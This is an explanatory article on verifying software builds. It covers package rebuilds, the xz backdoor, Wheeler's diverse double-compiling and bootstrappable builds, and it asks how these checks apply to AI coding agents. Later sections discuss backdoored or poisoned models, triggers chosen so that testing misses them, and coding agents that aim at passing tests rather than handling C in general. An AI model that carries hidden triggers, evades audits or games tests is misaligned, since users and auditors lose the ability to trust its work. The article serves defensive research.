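OSS Rebuild is a Google project that rebuilds popular packages and publishes attestations of the results. Solarin and colleagues ran it and their own program on the same 600 packages. OSS Rebuild verified 158 of them and their program 331. The gap was widest for popular Rust packages that OSS Rebuild didn't already cover, where it verified none and their program verified 74%. But for npm packages that it did cover, OSS Rebuild verified 46% and their program 39%, because OSS Rebuild's maintainers had written suitable instructions for them. Both tools failed to verify the same 39% of the 600 packages.

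Dietrich and White examined PyPI more closely, using OSS Rebuild and Oracle's tool Macaron. They tested only popular releases without compiled code, which should be among the easier ones to rebuild.

| Result | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Releases attempted | 10,449 | 10,449 |
| Rebuilt | 7,106 (68.0%) | 5,908 (56.5%) |
| Byte-identical to the PyPI file | 1,092 (15.4% of rebuilds) | 1,131 (19.1% of rebuilds) |
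| Python source confirmed to match | 5,960 (83.9% of rebuilds) | 5,541 (93.8% of rebuilds) |
| Shown to be equivalent | 3,588 (60.2% of confirmed matches) | 4,374 (78.9% of confirmed matches) |

The last row comes from a program that Dietrich and White wrote to discount harmless differences, such as comments and formatting in Python files, or the name of the packaging tool if that tool is on a trusted list. The program records each rule it applies, so an engineer can see why two packages counted as equivalent. The percentages in that row have a smaller denominator than those above them. As a share of all the releases attempted, the tools reached equivalence for 34% and 42%.

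Ignoring harmless differences makes rebuilds much more useful as an alarm. A security team that investigated every non-identical rebuild would have to look at more than four out of five rebuilds, and would soon stop paying attention. However, a rule could ignore something harmful. Dietrich and White designed their rules to ignore only details that can't affect behaviour, but they checked this by careful reading, not with a machine-checked proof.

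Registries that build their own packages do much better. Dietrich and White cite a study that rebuilt more than 700,000 packages from Nix, a system that records every input to a build. Between 69% and 91% of the rebuilds were byte-identical to the originals, with higher rates for more recent packages. Solarin and colleagues describe Debian's rates as high too. F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, also builds apps from source and can compare its build with the developer's before distributing the developer's version. Unlike PyPI, these projects control the build machines and know what went into each build.

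### What a rebuild catches

Rebuilding from source is a good way to catch artifacts that differ from their source. The malicious LiteLLM versions, for example, contained code that never appeared in the main repository. The attacker's code in OpenAPI React Query Codegen was likewise in pull requests and not in any release the maintainers had reviewed, so a rebuild from the maintainers' source would not have contained it.

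Rebuilding may also be fast enough to help. Dietrich and White's experiment took about 24 days on one computer, or roughly three minutes per release for both tools together. The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for at least 40 minutes. But OSS Rebuild couldn't rebuild LiteLLM 1.83.13, a later release, because it didn't support the project's packaging tool, and Macaron failed on another later release because a build dependency was missing. A registry that blocked every package it couldn't rebuild would have blocked these legitimate releases. Solarin and colleagues suggest that registries start by publishing results and warnings.

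A rebuild's starting point also matters, as the 2024 xz attack showed. A maintainer known as Jia Tan, who had spent more than two years gaining the project's trust, put a backdoor in xz, a compression library found on most Linux systems. Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered it while investigating why logins had become slightly slower. Most of the malicious material was in the public repository, disguised as test data. But the script that activated it during a build was only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that many Linux distributions build from.

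A build from the repository would therefore have produced a clean library. But a distribution that rebuilt its xz package from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor and recorded a match. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script, but a reviewer might have ignored it because release archives often contain generated files that aren't in the repository.

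The only change in the malicious Cline release was an install script, which npm packages declare in the same file as harmless details such as the description. A comparison that skipped the whole file as metadata would have missed the change. Install scripts run on the user's machine, so a comparison has to treat them as code. L3 allows differences only in content that doesn't run, which should rule out such a change. However, Solarin and colleagues acknowledge that their list of harmless differences may be too permissive in places, and they don't treat an L3 match as proof of safety.

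### What a rebuild misses

If malicious code is already in the source, a rebuild will reproduce it. In June 2026, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add malicious commits to several of the company's repositories without code review. According to Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, Red Hat's own workflows then built at least 32 malicious packages with valid provenance. In July, an attacker used a token stolen from an automated account to do much the same to AsyncAPI, a project that makes tools for describing messaging services (Microsoft, 2026). In both cases, rebuilding the packages from the commits that produced them should have resulted in a match.

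The newest version of SLSA adds a separate set of levels for source code to cover this gap. These record whether a change went through the project's required review, so users could reject a package built from unreviewed commits. This would help in a case like Red Hat's, but it would help less against a backdoor that a compromised coding agent wrote and a reviewer approved, because the records would correctly show that the change was reviewed.

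Agents can give different answers to the same request, so if one writes or edits files while a package is being built, a rebuild may not match the original package even if nobody tampered with either. A project can avoid this by saving the agent's output in the repository before the build starts. The rebuild can then confirm that the package contains what the agent wrote, but not whether the agent should have written it.

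A rebuild also fails to detect a corrupted compiler like Thompson's if every rebuilder uses it. This is especially likely because even a slightly different compiler version can change the artifact, so rebuilders try to use the same tools as the original developers. They can use a wider range of tools if equivalent results are accepted instead of only identical ones. For example, a Python package built with a different version of the packaging tool can pass Dietrich and White's comparison, so users depend less on the original version. Equivalence is harder to establish for compiled programs, because two compilers can turn the same source into very different instructions. Diverse double-compiling avoids this problem by using the second compiler to rebuild the first.

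## How does diverse double-compiling detect a corrupted compiler?

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) uses a second compiler to check whether a compiler's binary matches its source code. In the simplest case, the second compiler builds a new copy of the first from source, and this copy then compiles the same source again. If the result is identical to the original binary, that binary does what its source specifies and nothing else. This conclusion depends mainly on the second compiler not containing the same backdoor.

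The programmer Henry Spencer suggested the idea in a few sentences online in 1998. Wheeler named it and developed it in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), which covered only compilers that compile themselves. His 2009 dissertation extended the method to other compilers and added formal proofs.

### The procedure

Wheeler's notation uses c for a compiler binary and s for source code.

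| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| cA | The compiler under test |
| sA | The source code that supposedly produced cA |
| cP | The parent, which is the compiler that supposedly turned sA into cA |
| sP | The parent's source code |
| cT | The trusted compiler, which the tester chooses |

The parent is often an older version of the same compiler. But developers commonly compile a new version twice, the second time with itself, so that the compiler benefits from its own improvements. In that case, the parent has the same source as cA.

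Before starting, the tester should repeat the process that supposedly produced cA and check that it gives the same file. Wheeler compares this regeneration check to the control in an experiment. If it fails, the tester is missing some detail of the original build, such as a setting or a library version, and DDC would fail for the same reason. In Wheeler's experience this is common. Passing is weak evidence of security, since Thompson's corrupted compiler would pass too. (The AI-written compiler in *TinyMonOS* (2026) passes a check of this kind, which can't rule out a backdoor inherited from the older compiler that first built it.)

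DDC itself has three steps:

1. The trusted compiler cT compiles the parent's source, sP. Wheeler calls the result stage1.
2. Stage1 compiles sA. The result is stage2.
3. The tester compares stage2 with cA, bit by bit.

The compiler under test doesn't run during either compilation, so a backdoor inside it has no opportunity to copy itself into stage2.

### Why stage2 should match when stage1 doesn't

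Two different compilers almost never produce the same binary from the same source, and DDC doesn't require them to. Wheeler's example is a short C program that prints the result of 2+2. Two compilers will turn it into different machine code, but both versions will print 4.

The same is true when the program is a compiler. Stage1 and an honest parent cP come from the same source, sP, but cT built stage1 and a different compiler built cP, so the two binaries differ. Stage1 may be slower or even run on a different kind of processor. But both follow the rules in sP for translating code, so they should write the same file when they compile sA, regardless of which compiler is used as cT.

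The file sizes Cox measured show how the test would have turned out for Thompson's compiler, assuming the tester had a second compiler for 1970s C. Here sP and sA are the same clean source code.

| Step | Clean compiler under test | Thompson's corrupted compiler under test |
|---|---|---|
| Regeneration check | 10,724 bytes, a match | 12,918 bytes, a match |
| cT compiles the source | Stage1, whose size depends on cT | The same stage1 |
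| Stage1 compiles the source | 10,724 bytes | 10,724 bytes |
| Compare stage2 with cA | Match | Mismatch |

A more careful attacker might have kept the size the same, but a bit-by-bit comparison would still have found the difference.

### What the proofs establish

Wheeler expressed the argument in first-order logic, a standard formal language for proofs. One program, Prover9, found the proofs and another, Ivy, checked them. Without the details about languages and machines, the main result is:

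(stage2 = cA) → exactly_correspond(cA, sA)

If stage2 and cA are identical, then cA does exactly what sA specifies, because stage2 does. The trusted compiler translates sP accurately, so stage1 behaves as sP specifies. Since sP specifies a compiler that translates sA accurately, stage2 corresponds to sA.

The test would be of little use if honest compilers usually failed it, so Wheeler also proved that stage2 and cA are always identical when cA is honest and certain other conditions hold. One condition is that the parent binary corresponds to its own source. A third proof shows that this condition holds if an earlier compiler, the "grandparent", accurately compiled the parent from that source.

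| Assumption | Needed for a match to prove correspondence? | Needed for an honest compiler to match? |
|---|---|---|
| cT translates sP accurately | Yes | Yes |
| The tester ran both compilations as described, on the right source code | Yes | Yes |
| sP describes a compiler that translates sA accurately | Yes | No |
| A compiler built from sP is deterministic and portable when it compiles sA | No | Yes |
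| cP corresponds to sP | No | Yes |
| cA really came from compiling sA with cP | No | Yes |

The other formal assumptions are definitions. One is that accurate translation produces a binary that corresponds to its source. Another is that two binaries built correctly from the same deterministic and portable source give the same output for the same input. The last defines what compiling involves, such as adjusting settings for the target machine and discarding warning messages. Beyond these formal assumptions, the tester needs genuine copies of the files and a trustworthy program to compare them, because a compromised machine could report a match whatever the files contained.

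A *deterministic* compiler always gives the same output for the same input, and a *portable* one does so on all the machines involved. These properties only prevent false alarms. A compiler that makes some choices at random could fail the test without any attack, but a match would still be good evidence. A mismatch shows that at least one assumption in the last column is false, but not which one. The cause might be a backdoor in cA or just a forgotten build setting.

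### How good the trusted compiler has to be

The trusted compiler has to translate only one program correctly, the parent's source. It can be slow, fail on other programs or even insert a backdoor into every login program it compiles. Wheeler calls a compiler trusted if there is good reason to believe that nothing in it would affect the result of this test.

Even a trusted compiler that tampers with sP would normally cause a mismatch. To hide an attack, it would have to give stage2 the same backdoor as cA, bit for bit. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt every compiler that a tester might use, and make each of them recognise the compiler under test. The tester can choose a compiler after the attack, repeat the test with several, or write a new one and keep it secret. This reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to protect many things and the attacker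 needs to break only one.

The tester can improve the odds by choosing a cT that shares no code with cA, or one released before cA existed, preferably from the original disks. An older version of cA is a weaker choice, since both may descend from the same corrupted binary. Running the test on a different processor and operating system helps too. The tester can also rename variables or reorder parts of sP without changing what the program does, which would break simple source matching like Thompson's.

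Wheeler argues against using cT for everything, even if it is reliable, because it may be too slow or limited for everyday work and because everyone would then depend on it alone. With DDC, an attacker has to corrupt both compilers.

### Why somebody still has to read the source

A match shows that a binary corresponds to its source, but the source may itself be harmful. Wheeler gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 Update 2, which quietly added data-collection calls to the programs it compiled. DDC would not normally catch such calls, because a compiler built honestly from the same source would also add them. DDC lets reviewers read source code, which they do all the time, instead of machine code.

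They need to read the parent's source as well as the compiler's own. Suppose an attacker adds Thompson's two rules to the source of version 2 of a compiler and removes them from version 3. The developers use version 2 to build version 3, so the version 3 binary has the backdoor even though its source is clean. If the tester used version 2 as the parent, DDC would report a match, because the trusted compiler would build the malicious rules into stage1, which would then insert them into stage2. This breaks the assumption that sP describes an accurate compiler, and only somebody who read version 2's source would know. Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack and recommends running DDC on every release before anyone uses it to compile the next.

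### Wheeler's tests, and what went wrong

Wheeler first tried DDC on tcc, a small C compiler, with the much larger GNU compiler GCC as the trusted compiler. The result did not match the original tcc binary, and after a long search he found two causes, neither malicious. One was a bug in how tcc handled certain small numbers. When tcc compiled itself, it sometimes chose longer instructions than necessary, while a copy of tcc built with GCC chose the short ones. The tcc developers had already listed this bug in their notes. The other cause was two unused bytes that tcc never set, so they held whatever was already in memory. After Wheeler made small changes to avoid both problems, the binaries matched exactly.

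He then tested DDC on a compiler known to be corrupt. Goerigk had written two versions of a small compiler for the Lisp language, one with a trusting-trust backdoor. Both compiled a simple arithmetic program correctly and reproduced themselves from the clean source. But when given a sample login program to compile, the corrupted version substituted a different program. With an ordinary Lisp system as cT, DDC produced a result that matched the clean binary and differed from the corrupted one. A listing of the differences immediately showed code that looked for the login program, which no clean compiler would contain.

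To show that the method works on a large compiler, Wheeler also applied it to GCC's C compiler. He and Aaron Hatcher wanted to test the copy that came with Fedora, a version of Linux. Even with help from Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, they could not recreate it, because nobody had recorded every detail of the original build. Wheeler instead built his own binary from the GCC 3.0.4 source and tested that, with Intel's C compiler as cT. He chose this old version of GCC partly because Intel's compiler could not easily compile three newer ones he tried.

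This test also failed at first. GCC stored the name of a working folder in its binary, so both builds had to use the same name. One build script relied on an obsolete form of a standard command. The hardest problem was that GCC's build process reused one library built by the previous compiler, when it was supposed to recompile everything with the new one. The finished program therefore contained code from two compilers. Once Wheeler forced the process to rebuild the library, the results were identical.

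The GCC test shows that DDC can handle a large, widely used compiler. It doesn't show that the GCC binaries on people's computers were clean, because Wheeler tested one he had built for the purpose. The test also left out the assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program. Every unexpected mismatch in the three tests had an innocent cause, which is reassuring but also shows how much work it can take to investigate a false alarm. Wheeler later advised compiler developers to keep full records of their builds and to avoid unusual language features so that other compilers can handle their source.

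Wheeler knows of at least one real-world use of diverse double-compiling by other people. Developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler, built it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC and got identical files each time. They later used tcc too. Wheeler welcomed these checks but thought they added only limited confidence, because three of them used versions of the same compiler on similar systems. He also mentions a 2023 master's thesis by Niklas Rosencrantz, which demonstrates the attack and the defence on cryptocurrency software with an imaginary theft of bitcoin.

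### Starting from a program small enough to read

GNU Mes is part of a different approach, called *bootstrappable builds*. Its developers try to do without an existing compiler binary instead of checking one. They start with a program so small that a person can read every byte, use it to build a slightly more capable tool, and continue until they have a modern compiler.

Most Linux distributions start from a collection of ready-made binaries, including a compiler, called the *seed*. *Reduced Binary Seed Bootstrap* (2018) put the seed of one distribution, Guix, at about 250 MB and said that inspecting it was next to impossible. Guix then roughly halved the seed by replacing GCC and related tools with Mes. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) announced that more than 22,000 packages could now be traced back to a 357-byte program.

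That program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the byte each pair represents. Its source is a list of such pairs with comments, so a reader can compare the source and the binary byte by byte. Standard text tools can also do the conversion, so anyone who doubts the binary can make it another way. Guix considers the binary close enough to its source to treat the 357 bytes as source code.

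A set of tools called stage0 then builds up from hex0 to M2-Planet, a simple C compiler. M2-Planet builds Mes, Mes builds tcc, and tcc builds an old version of GCC, which is the starting point for newer versions. Mes is a good place to apply DDC because it is small enough for several compilers to build, and an error in it would affect everything built from it.

Guix users have to trust more than the 357-byte seed. When Guix made its announcement, a program of about 25 MB, roughly 70,000 times the size of the seed, still controlled the first builds. The builds also ran on an existing Linux kernel, so the "almost" in the headline of LWN's *The Guix (almost) full-source bootstrap* (2023) is accurate. At the time, the method worked only on PCs with Intel-compatible processors, though the developers were working on support for others.

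Keeping the chain intact also takes continual work. Building GCC has required a C++ compiler since 2013, and building the GNU C library has required Python since 2018. After each change, the chain has to either produce another large piece of software first or go through an older version of GCC or the library that doesn't need it.

*A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell* (Huberdeau, 2026) proposes a higher starting point, the shell, which is the program that interprets typed commands on Unix-like systems. Huberdeau's C compiler, pnut, can run in any standard shell and build itself and then tcc from readable source code. According to NLnet's *Pnut*, this approach takes fewer steps and does not need a separate seed for each type of computer. A shell is far too large to check byte by byte, but a tester can repeat the build in several independent shells and compare the results,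 which applies the idea behind DDC to the shell.

### A backdoor in a tool that isn't a compiler

Any program in a seed could hide a backdoor. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with strip, a routine tool that removes unneeded information from finished binaries. They replaced the copy of strip in the seed of the Linux distribution NixOS with a tampered one, without changing any source code or build instructions. The tampered copy altered each new version of strip it processed, along with almost every other program.

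The researchers built a complete graphical installer this way. Of the 3,791 programs in it that a user could run from the command line, all except Firefox displayed their harmless message. Firefox's build instructions skip strip. Every package built successfully and no functional test failed. Because strip works on finished binaries, the attack reached programs written in several languages and, unlike Thompson's, did not depend on recognising source code.

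An attacker would first have to get a tampered file into the seed, and the prototype was easy to spot. But DDC could easily miss a less conspicuous version. If the tester replaces only the compiler, the same strip processes both cA and stage2 and makes the same changes to each, so the two still match. A reproducible build that starts from the same seed also reproduces the backdoor exactly.

This is consistent with Wheeler's proofs, which assume that nothing in the test environment tampers with the result, but it shows that the "environment" includes more than people might expect. A tester who used an independent copy of strip should see a mismatch. Wheeler also suggests treating the supporting tools as part of the compiler under test, which requires their source code and more work. Malka and colleagues point to bootstrappable builds as a way to address the root cause, since a 357-byte seed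 is too small to contain a ready-made strip.

### Comparing the two approaches

| | Diverse double-compiling | Bootstrapping from a tiny seed |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Evidence about a binary that people already use | A new compiler that doesn't descend from an existing one |
| Main cost | A second compiler, exact build records and time spent on false alarms | Building and maintaining a long chain of small and old compilers |
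| What users still have to trust | That cT doesn't share the backdoor; the tools and machine that run the test | The seed, any remaining ready-made binaries and the machine |
| Source to review | The compiler and its parent | Every program in the chain |

DDC is usually easier for someone who wants to check one compiler and has good records of how its developers built it. Bootstrapping requires far more work at the start, but one chain can serve a whole distribution. A compiler from a bootstrapped chain would also make a good cT for testing the binaries that most people use.

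### Hardware, operating systems and who runs the test

In both approaches, the computer's operating system might interfere. For example, it could show a clean compiler to anyone who inspects the file but run a different one. A tester can avoid this by shutting the machine down and reading its disk from another computer. Wheeler also suggests extending the test to the operating system and everything else on the machine, as long as the source code is available. The trusted compiler should run on an isolated computer with no network connection.

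DDC can in principle cover a processor's microcode, which is software, but comparing two physical chips is much harder than comparing two files. Real chips have small defects, so even untampered copies differ, and a match would apply only to the particular chip examined. Chip designers may not even be allowed to see the full layout of components they license from other companies. Wheeler thinks X-ray imaging might eventually help. For now, running DDC on different types of processor makes it less likely that the same hardware backdoor affects both sides of the comparison, though it can't rule this out.

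Another objection is that hardly anyone will run the test. Wheeler expected this and proposed that organisations people already trust, such as government agencies, run it for them. These organisations would publish fingerprints of the binaries and source code that matched, and users would only need to compare their own copies. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) acknowledges that the services that already rebuild packages independently are vulnerable to trusting-trust attacks, so they are not a substitute.

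## Does diverse double-compiling work when the tool is an AI agent?

Diverse double-compiling, as Wheeler described it, doesn't work on an AI agent because it ends with a bit-by-bit comparison of two files, and an uncompromised agent can produce many different files from the same request. The technique still works on the compilers and build tools that agents maintain, and parts of the idea apply to agents' harnesses and models.

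### DDC's assumptions, applied to an agent

A flaw could hide in an agent's harness or in its model. The harness's source is ordinary code or, if another agent wrote that code, the specification that agent worked from. The model's source is its training data and the process that turned the data into weights.

| What DDC relies on | Compiler | Harness written from a specification | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
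| Source with one meaning | A language standard | English, which leaves many choices open | Data and code, if the developer records every detail |
| The same output every time | Normal | Varies between runs | Varies between training runs |
| An independent second tool | Another compiler | An agent that uses an unrelated model | Separately written training software |
| Source that people can read | Yes | Yes | Far too large |
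| Inputs that matter | The source of the compiler and its parent | Every future task | Every future prompt |

A compiler's source determines how it will translate the next program. Two harnesses built from the same coding agent specification should accept the same commands, but the specification doesn't determine what code they write when somebody asks for a login page, so there is no reason to expect their output to match.

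A model's source is harder to define than a compiler's. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, lists the training code, data, settings, random numbers, software and hardware among the things that determine a model's behavior. Even a developer who releases everything may be unable to reproduce the weights.

The last row of the table matters because experiments have found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, which seems to undermine any check that relies on a second program. Wheeler replied to this objection that DDC needs the second compiler to be right about only one pair of inputs, the source code of the compiler and its parent. An agent has to behave well on every task it receives, so the objection applies to it in full.

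### What deterministic inference restores

At a temperature setting of 0, a model always chooses the most likely next token, so it should produce the same text every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes asking a model the same question 1,000 times at this setting and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

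The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Another user's request can therefore change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

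The researchers rewrote the calculations to use the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers became identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the time from 26 seconds to 42. The slowdown varies a lot between systems. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request for deterministic output could cut a server's throughput by 56%, because every other request in the batch had to use the slower calculations too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead from building determinism into both training and inference.

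Existing deterministic modes don't always produce identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running models, in four configurations. With a Llama model, three of the four gave identical results throughout. With a Gemma model, all four had mismatches in every type of test. The researchers then built their own engine, which matched in all 5,488 comparisons, and proved that it is deterministic. The proof assumes that the compiler that turns the engine's code into GPU instructions works correctly, so Thompson's problem remains. The guarantee also covers only a fixed set-up. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that changing the number or version of GPUs can change a model's answers.

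An auditor also needs a log of everything else that could vary, such as web pages, registry listings and command output, to replay an agent's whole run. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) records the model's replies as well, because hosted models don't reliably give the same reply to the same input, and reports how often the replayed actions match the originals. Replay was exact with a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

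An inexact match can also be useful. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider and the checker used the same random seed, and more than 98% of their tokens matched. Within 300 tokens, the checker could tell whether the provider had secretly used a compressed version of the model. But the method combines evidence from many tokens, so it is probably better at catching a provider that always runs the wrong model than an attacker who changes one word of code. The checker also needs the weights, which customers of a closed model don't have. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that providers publish a cryptographic commitment to their model and later prove, for selected requests, that they used that model.

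A successful replay is good evidence that the stated model produced the output from the logged input. Replay would expose a provider that swapped the model, or a harness that altered the code after the model wrote it. However, a model with a backdoor would produce the same malicious output again. Replay is therefore equivalent to Wheeler's regeneration check, which Thompson's corrupted compiler would have passed.

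### Testing the compilers that agents maintain

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) doesn't depend on who wrote the source code. When an agent maintains a compiler, its changes are text in a repository, and the compiler built from that text can be as deterministic as any other. DDC would detect a self-reproducing backdoor that an agent inserted into the compiler's binary on a build machine.

Somebody still has to review the source, and the work involved is about the same as for a compiler that people maintain. There could be more work if agents release versions more often, since each release needs its own test. Another agent could investigate any false alarms, preferably one that uses a different model from the suspected agent.

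### Regenerating a harness from its specification

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a coding agent that wrote a new version of itself. The experiment began with a 926-word specification for a simple agent. A language model wrote the specification, which was short enough for an engineer to check in under five minutes. Given the specification and a one-line prompt, Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, wrote the agent as a single Python file that needed no manual edits. The new agent then wrote another implementation from the same inputs. Monperrus checked both programs by hand and found that they met the specification.

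The experiment resembles a compiler compiling itself, but the check at the end is weaker. A harness can meet its entire specification and still do something extra, which a DDC match would rule out. Monperrus also warns that a compromise in the model's weights could spread undetected through every generation, and recommends pinning the model version and logging each run.

A closer equivalent of DDC would be to have two unrelated agents implement the same specification, then compare how the resulting harnesses behave. Monperrus recommends a similar comparison for finding ambiguities in a specification, but did not run one. To ensure that any differences came from the harnesses alone, a tester could connect both to a stand-in that gives scripted replies instead of a real model, and then compare the commands they run, the files they open and the text they send to the model. This could reveal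 a harness that uploads private files, or one with an added instruction like those in Roesner and Kohno's contaminated agents.

Generating a second harness takes little work if one prompt is enough. Most of the work would go into writing the tests and investigating harmless differences, and it would grow with the size of the specification. Monperrus cites a specification of about 34,900 words for a project called Attractor.

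McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, proposes comparing the code itself. Several models each write a solution, the others score how likely they would have been to write it, and the solution with the best score is chosen. McDanel acknowledges that this works only if the models don't share a flaw and the malicious change is a fairly large part of the code. Size matters because the score is an average over all the tokens. Changing a single word can be enough to turn off a certificate check, but if one token in a 1,000-token program scored 10 points worse than normal, the average would move by only 0.01.

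### Why random tests miss rare triggers

Comparing behaviour reveals a flaw only if one of the tests sets it off. If a fraction *p* of inputs trigger the flaw, the chance that *n* random tests all miss it is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose one input in a million triggers a backdoor. A million random tests would still have about a 37% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about three million tests, and reducing it to 1% takes about 4.6 million, which would cost $460,000 at ten cents per test. Comparing two harnesses lets the tester look for differences without knowing the right answers, but it doesn't make any test more likely to hit the trigger.

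Random testing has almost no chance of finding a secret phrase. A sequence of five words from a list of 10,000 has 10²⁰ possibilities, and trying them all at a million tests per second would take about three million years. The attacker can also pick a trigger that is common only where the victim works, like the file path containing a company's name in Hu and colleagues' experiments, which tests elsewhere might never include.

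Wheeler explains why no procedure can always decide whether two programs behave the same. If one existed, two programs could each run it on the pair of them, then behave differently if the result was "same" and identically if it was "different". DDC avoids this problem by requiring identical files, which is much easier to check. Two honest harnesses will rarely be identical, so the tester has to compare their behaviour.

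### Retraining or auditing the model

Training a model at least produces a file that somebody could in principle recreate exactly. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights so that outsiders can repeat the process bit for bit. They fixed the order of the data, the random numbers and the calculations so that different types of hardware give the same result. An auditor can replay one training step on an ordinary computer and check it against the published record, and many auditors together could cover the whole run. Training took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs, and the reproducible method used about five times as much GPU time as a well-optimised ordinary one.

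This kind of audit can catch a developer who trained on undisclosed data, but only if it checks nearly every training step. One step covers 4.7 million tokens, more than enough to hold the 250 documents that can be enough to plant a simple backdoor. If the auditors skipped a tenth of the steps at random, an attacker who had tampered with just one would have a 10% chance of escaping detection.

The audit also can't detect poison in the published data. OPEN-1B trained on roughly 400 billion tokens, which would take a person more than 2,000 years to read without a break. Unlike a DDC match, an exact match here leaves auditors with a source that nobody can read in full.

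Every auditor also relies on RepOps, a library of calculations owned by Gensyn, the company that trained the model. If the library were corrupt, all the auditors could agree on the same wrong result. The scheme is therefore closer to a reproducible build than to DDC. A separately written library that produced bit-for-bit identical results would provide the second tool that DDC requires.

Retraining the largest models is much further off. Hatta considers it unrealistic to demand full reproducibility of a model with a trillion weights at 2026 prices, and suggests starting with small models and checking samples of the training run.

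Even if a model passes an audit, people may run a different file, since many download a compressed version that someone else made. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 popular collections of compressed models and found none that recorded everything needed to repeat the compression exactly. But after working out the missing settings for four of the collections, they recreated seven of eight files bit for bit. Such a match shows that nobody tampered with the model during compression, but a backdoor in the original weights would remain in the compressed file.

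An auditor can instead search the finished model for backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger. It found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Backdoors that make a model write insecure code are closer to what a coding agent might hide, and the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of the six models that had them. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights.

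*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which found phrases similar to a model's trigger without setting off the backdoor. Hints like these are far more useful than random tests because they narrow the auditor's search. Either method could miss a backdoor, so a clean result is weaker evidence than a DDC match.

### Can AI supply the second compiler?

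Wheeler suggested writing a secret compiler just for DDC, but few testers could have afforded to. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, Anthropic, February 2026) describes an experiment that makes the idea look much more practical. In two weeks, 16 agents running Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line C compiler for just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux for three types of processor.

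Regehr (2026), whose research group makes tools that test compilers with random programs, cites early results in which the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from another. Regehr then had OpenAI's Codex fix the bugs as they turned up. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 tests with each tool found no more bugs, though Regehr expects others remain in parts of C the tools don't cover.

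These bugs matter less for DDC than for everyday use, because a mistake would normally cause a false alarm instead of hiding a backdoor. It also doesn't matter that the compiler produces slow code or accepts many invalid programs, as Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* reports. But false alarms may be common. The compiler expert Chris Lattner, quoted by Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*, saw signs that the agents had aimed at passing tests more than at handling C in general. Current versions of GCC also need a C++ compiler, so this C compiler could directly test only compilers written in C, such as tcc or an old version of GCC.

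The new compiler isn't fully independent of GCC either. To find bugs, Carlini's agents built most of Linux with GCC and the rest with their own compiler, then checked whether the result worked. The agents could have copied GCC's visible mistakes, but a hidden backdoor would be unlikely to pass into their source code. The compiler's reliance on GCC's tools is a bigger concern. It still calls GCC for a small part of Linux on PCs, and Carlini used GCC's assembler and linker for the demonstration because the compiler's own were unreliable. If both sides of a DDC test used the same corrupted linker, their outputs could still match, as they could with the tampered copy of strip.

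If the same model writes the second compiler and maintains the compiler under test, an attacker who had compromised that model could try to put matching backdoors in both. A tester can reduce this risk by using a model from another developer, but the two models may have learned from much of the same code. Regehr points out that Codex's training data includes many C compilers. Shape of Code searched for some of the comments in the agents' compiler and found no copies elsewhere, though two models can learn the same mistake without copying any text.

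## Do different AI models fail independently?

Programs written by different AI models fail on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Letting several programs vote still prevents many failures, but two experiments from 2026 found that it helped much less than it would if the programs failed independently. The same attacker can succeed even against models that make quite different mistakes.

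### Programs that vote

In *N-version programming*, several people or teams each write a program for the same specification. All the programs run on each input, and the majority answer wins. Hardware engineers had long installed three copies of a critical part so that two working copies could outvote a broken one. Even two programs can be useful, since a disagreement shows that something is wrong. Railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red whenever two programs gave different results.

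Suppose each of three programs fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, and the failures have nothing to do with one another. The chance that at least two fail on the same input, and so spoil the vote, is:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

If *p* is one in a thousand, the result is about three in a million, over 300 times lower than for a single program. Some people inferred that the individual programs didn't have to be very good. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a suggestion that hobbyists could supply them by mail order. Their experiment, published in 1986, tested whether the failures are unrelated.

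Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor based on a set of radar points. The students weren't allowed to discuss the task. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then ran on a million more alongside a reference program.

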